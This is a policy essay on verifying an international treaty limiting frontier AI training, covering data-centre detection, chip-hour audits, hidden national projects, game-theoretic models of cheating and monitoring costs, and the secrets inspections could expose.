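One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may do much better, but nobody is trying to hide the sites in the table. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government could disguise a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

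A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours, at the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume. Satellites therefore can't enforce such a strict limit, and inspectors would depend on nearly complete chip records. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) lists the burden of proving a negative among the main challenges. Even if every data centre that China showed inspectors complied, that wouldn't prove it had no hidden ones.

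### Checking what the chips are doing

A data centre could run a forbidden training job even if all its chips had been counted. The basic method for catching this resembles a financial audit. The operator declares what every chip did and for how long. Inspectors check the declarations, then assess whether the unexplained time would be enough for a violation.

A site with 100,000 H100s provides 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP takes only about 280,000 chip-hours at the efficiency used above, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6 per cent of those chip-hours to rule out a run of that size. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examine would ban only training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, and reaching that limit would occupy the whole site for almost four months. An audit that missed 5 per cent of the chip-hours would be useless for enforcing a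 limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but quite good for enforcing one of 10²⁷.

Inspectors could check a declaration by rerunning part of the declared job and comparing the results. They would need a computer that both countries trusted, because the job might contain a company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three are kinds of equipment that could supply further evidence, and three are ways of getting it from people.

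| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into AI chips | Each chip keeps a secure record of its activity | Basic security features exist, but many chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research and new devices, some of which could fit existing chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Measurements show how much work the site did in total | Needs research, sensors and trusted computers |
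| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Could start fairly soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question researchers and technicians | Could start fairly soon |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Already in use for other purposes |

Baker and colleagues think that any one layer, if complete, could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would make up for failures in any one of them. But they expect that a determined government could evade the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The three human layers could start sooner, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are, so they are likely to work worst in China.

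Baker and colleagues give no date for finishing the technical layers. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that most of the methods they examined needed years of research. Their most promising exception was a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks what it is doing. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and attach it to existing chips. Twenty months later, Alexander estimated that Plan A's monitoring equipment would take a year or two. That estimate covered a larger set of devices, but the expected wait had not become noticeably shorter.

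Cruder methods could fill some of the gap. Inspectors could limit the connections between small groups of chips, perhaps 128 in each, so that a group could send out an AI model's answers but not exchange the much larger volumes of data that training requires. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. Where inspectors still couldn't tell what a site was doing, they could ask for it to be switched off. Governments willing to give inspectors more access can make up for missing technology.

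### The secret project

Plan A assumes that China might cheat anyway. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research, and China hides about 500,000. A member of the AI Futures Project gave these figures in an online discussion, replying to a reader who asked why the hidden project would need more than ten years to make the progress an open race would make in about one.

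A hidden project would be slow mainly because it would have so few chips. The AI Futures Project's best guess, in a list of further work on its *Plan A*, is that a tenfold cut in research compute makes the final stretch towards superintelligence take six times as long, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to eight times. The hidden project would have 200 times less compute than open research had in 2029. If the same rule holds over a gap that large, the hidden project would be about 60 times slower, with a range of roughly 18 to 120.

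At one-sixtieth of the speed, a year's work would take 60 years, yet the reader worked out that the scenario's hidden project reaches superintelligence in about 2044. The difference is presumably mostly because Plan A makes research public, so the project could use new methods without having to develop them itself.

Such leaks could greatly shorten the wait. Scher and colleagues use a rate of progress at which the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds a year. If that rate continued and every improvement reached the hidden project, its 500,000 chips could do as much after five years as all the open research chips could at the start. If governments slowed the fall to one-third a year, it would take 13 years.

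The AI Futures Project wants AI allowed under an agreement to improve mainly through more compute, because China could copy a published method but not a data centre full of chips. Some methods are harder to copy because they work only at a very large scale or depend on huge collections of training tasks that a paper can't convey. Checking that researchers obeyed limits on new methods would be a separate task, for which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms, some for finding secret projects and others for watching the organisations most likely to make a breakthrough.

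The hidden project's speed also depends on how many chips it has. A reader quoted the project's estimate that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving America unambiguous evidence. The middle estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone would find them later. By the rule above, that many chips would make the hidden project about 26 times slower, rather than 60 times.

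Gan gives compute less weight than the AI Futures Project does. He assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so a project with 1/200 as much compute would be about 14 times slower. A year's work would take it about 14 years without leaks, and less with them. The claim that a secret project would need more than a decade depends heavily on whose assumption is right.

Stealing a finished model would be faster than copying the research behind it. The AI Futures Project says that Plan A depends to some extent on governments eventually agreeing on whether they can prevent such theft. It also says that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain. One member wrote that these projects become much more worrying if an agreement begins after AI can automate the engineering needed to build its successors. A country could then finish the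 work in secret with less time and fewer people, so a late agreement would need better chip records than an early one.

### When cheating pays

Finding every secret project may be unnecessary if governments expect to be caught often enough. Gan tests this with a game in which a leader and a follower agree to pause, but either might attempt a breakout, or secret advance. The first number in each box is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

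| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Without monitoring, the agreement is a prisoner's dilemma. The follower gets a payoff of 3.2 by cheating on a leader that pauses, and only 2.5 by keeping its promise. But if the leader discovers the cheating in time, it resumes advancing and both get 1.0.

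A 32 per cent chance of being caught is enough to remove the follower's temptation to break its promise, so the leader doesn't need to be nearly certain of catching a cheat. Cheating then gives the follower a 68 per cent chance of a payoff of 3.2 and a 32 per cent chance of 1.0, which averages about 2.5, the same as keeping the promise.

Monitoring has to catch the cheat before the follower catches up, which Gan puts at 12 months at the start of the pause. Enough monitoring to give a 32 per cent chance of detection in that time lowers each country's payoff by 0.86, to 1.64, which is still better than the 1.0 each would get from racing. Neither would accept a reduction of more than 1.5, because that is all it gains from cooperating.

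Both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause, so a follower that cheats later starts with more compute and catches up faster, even though its models are no better than before. The leader then needs more intensive monitoring, at a higher cost, to have the same chance of detecting the cheating in time.

| Month of the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Is cooperation still worth it? |
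|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower needs 6.89 months to catch up. Gan calls this catch-up time the critical window. From then on, enough monitoring would still be technically possible, but at least one government would rather race than pay for it.

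Other assumptions move the date a long way.

| Change to the main example | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | Month 25.5 |
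| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It never starts |

Shared safety research helps by making the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both countries. Gan assumes the research cuts the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent. Each government then has more to lose by cheating and will pay more for monitoring. If inspectors already visit the laboratories to verify the pause, checking the safety research might add little to the cost.

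An agreement would be harder to reach if the follower had as much compute as the leader. Because the follower could then catch up in only 4.4 months, deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would agree at the original price of monitoring, but an agreement could start at half that price. If China solves its chip shortage, a treaty will need much cheaper or faster verification than it would today.

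Gan invented the payoffs and the monitoring cost, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. His argument that the time to respond shrinks as chips accumulate is more dependable than the date. The game also shows only that cooperation is possible, since each country might still expect the other to race and so race too.

Even under an agreement that deters cheating, a government that cheated anyway would have a 68 per cent chance of success at the start of the pause. Reducing that to 10 per cent would require monitoring that cost each country 5.2, more than three times its gain from cooperating. Relying on deterrence may be acceptable if both leaders calculate carefully, but not if one badly overestimates his chances or believes that the other is already cheating.

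The threat to restart also has to be believable. Gan replaces the game's mild risk assumptions with those of his main scenario, in which a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather stay paused than restart if the follower broke the pause, and the follower would know it. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the threat believable. Cooperation works from then until month 10.4, when monitoring again costs too much. A government that is very afraid of AI may therefore be easier to persuade into an agreement but less able to enforce it.

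### Plan A's five years

Plan A would pause frontier development for five years, from 2035 to 2040. In Gan's main example, cooperation fails before a third of that time has passed. Even with monitoring at half the cost, cooperation is secure for only about half of the five years. His game covers a three-year pause, so it can't directly show what would happen in the fourth or fifth year.

Plan A has some advantages over the pause in Gan's game. In the game, a follower that cheats secretly runs its normal research programme. A cheat under Plan A would have to use whatever chips it had hidden, which would give the other side more time. The AI Futures Project also expects verification to improve during the 2030s, perhaps through reliable lie detectors and AI auditors that can inspect a system without revealing its secrets. Easier checks would work against the rising cost in Gan's model.

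Plan A would be harder to sustain in other ways. It keeps both countries' models at the same level, so a country that cheats gains a lead immediately. Gan finds that when the countries start level, no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout if any lead would be decisive. If a lead must reach six months to be decisive, enough monitoring is possible but costs more than either country gains from cooperating. If it must reach 12 months, cooperation lasts until month 12.4.

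Plan A's growing supply of chips is also a risk if the agreement collapses. Tom Davidson, whose objection the AI Futures Project summarises, calls the extra compute "dry tinder" because either country could quickly use it to develop more powerful AI. In Gan's model, faster growth in compute also ends cooperation sooner. But Plan A lets compute grow partly so that legal AI can improve without new methods that would help a hidden project. Limiting chips would make a sudden collapse less dangerous, but it would also give any project that had already hidden some a larger share of the world's compute.

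The two countries could adjust the terms as the pause went on. If the time a cheat needed to catch up fell to 8.6 months, an inspection system that took ten months to detect cheating would be too slow, although it would have been fast enough at the start. Gan suggests detection deadlines that tighten over time, or an earlier date for restarting. The governments would also need a procedure for doubtful evidence. In Gan's game, every report of cheating is public and true, but real evidence might be ambiguous, such as a satellite photograph of a warehouse with more chillers than it should need. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a sign of a serious violation, as inspectors sometimes do in nuclear disputes.

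Even perfect verification wouldn't keep a government in an agreement. Astral Codex Ten cites the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as an example of how briefly such deals can last. The United States left it in May 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. Chinese negotiators could reasonably question whether the United States would keep its promises after the next election. Even if campaigners used electoral pressure to get Washington into a treaty, voters could later elect a government that withdrew from it.

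### What inspectors would give away

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the openness needed to verify an agreement may also show a rival how to attack. If no level of openness is both safe and sufficient to show that each side is complying, the two sides keep arming even though both would prefer a deal.

Iraq in the 1990s is one of their examples. United Nations inspectors needed access to almost any site to confirm that Saddam Hussein had given up his banned weapons. In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed Iraq, and their targets included units that protected his rule. A few weeks later US officials acknowledged that American spies had worked among the inspectors. Even with no banned weapons left to hide, Saddam would have had good reason to keep inspectors out.

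AI inspectors would learn where a country kept its chips, how it powered and cooled them, and perhaps which ones its armed forces used. Plan A would also gather nearly all the chips into known sites. That is what a government would need to sabotage or bomb a rival's data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues propose threatening to do.

The locations of the largest sites are hardly secret. Epoch AI has estimated the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia. The greater danger is that inspectors, or the devices they install, would reveal what was inside. A network tap that can check a training run might also copy the model, and a country that was behind could gain more from stealing one model than from the treaty.

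Baker and colleagues hope to solve this with equipment that both sides have examined and that reports only whether a rule has been broken. Each government would have to believe that the other hadn't hidden anything in it. That will be difficult with chips designed in America. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a "backdoor", after American legislators proposed requiring exported chips to report their locations. Nvidia denied it. The episode suggests that the Chinese government would see features built into American chips as a threat, even if they could help to verify a treaty.

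Gan's model counts only the resources spent on monitoring, such as equipment and inspectors' time, and not the danger of revealing secrets. If more monitoring also made a country easier to attack or steal from, governments would stop wanting it sooner, and cooperation would end before month 18.9 or never begin. Cheaper equipment wouldn't help much if governments were mainly worried about exposure.

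How much a country must reveal to inspectors depends on what the agreement allows. Under a shared ceiling like Plan A's, companies would keep training new models, so inspectors would need to know a good deal about the work to be sure it stayed within the limit. Under a halt, inspectors would mostly have to confirm that the chips were switched off or running existing models, and they could do much of that by counting chips and limiting the connections between them. A halt would protect more of China's secrets than a shared ceiling, but it would leave China behind for as long as it lasted.
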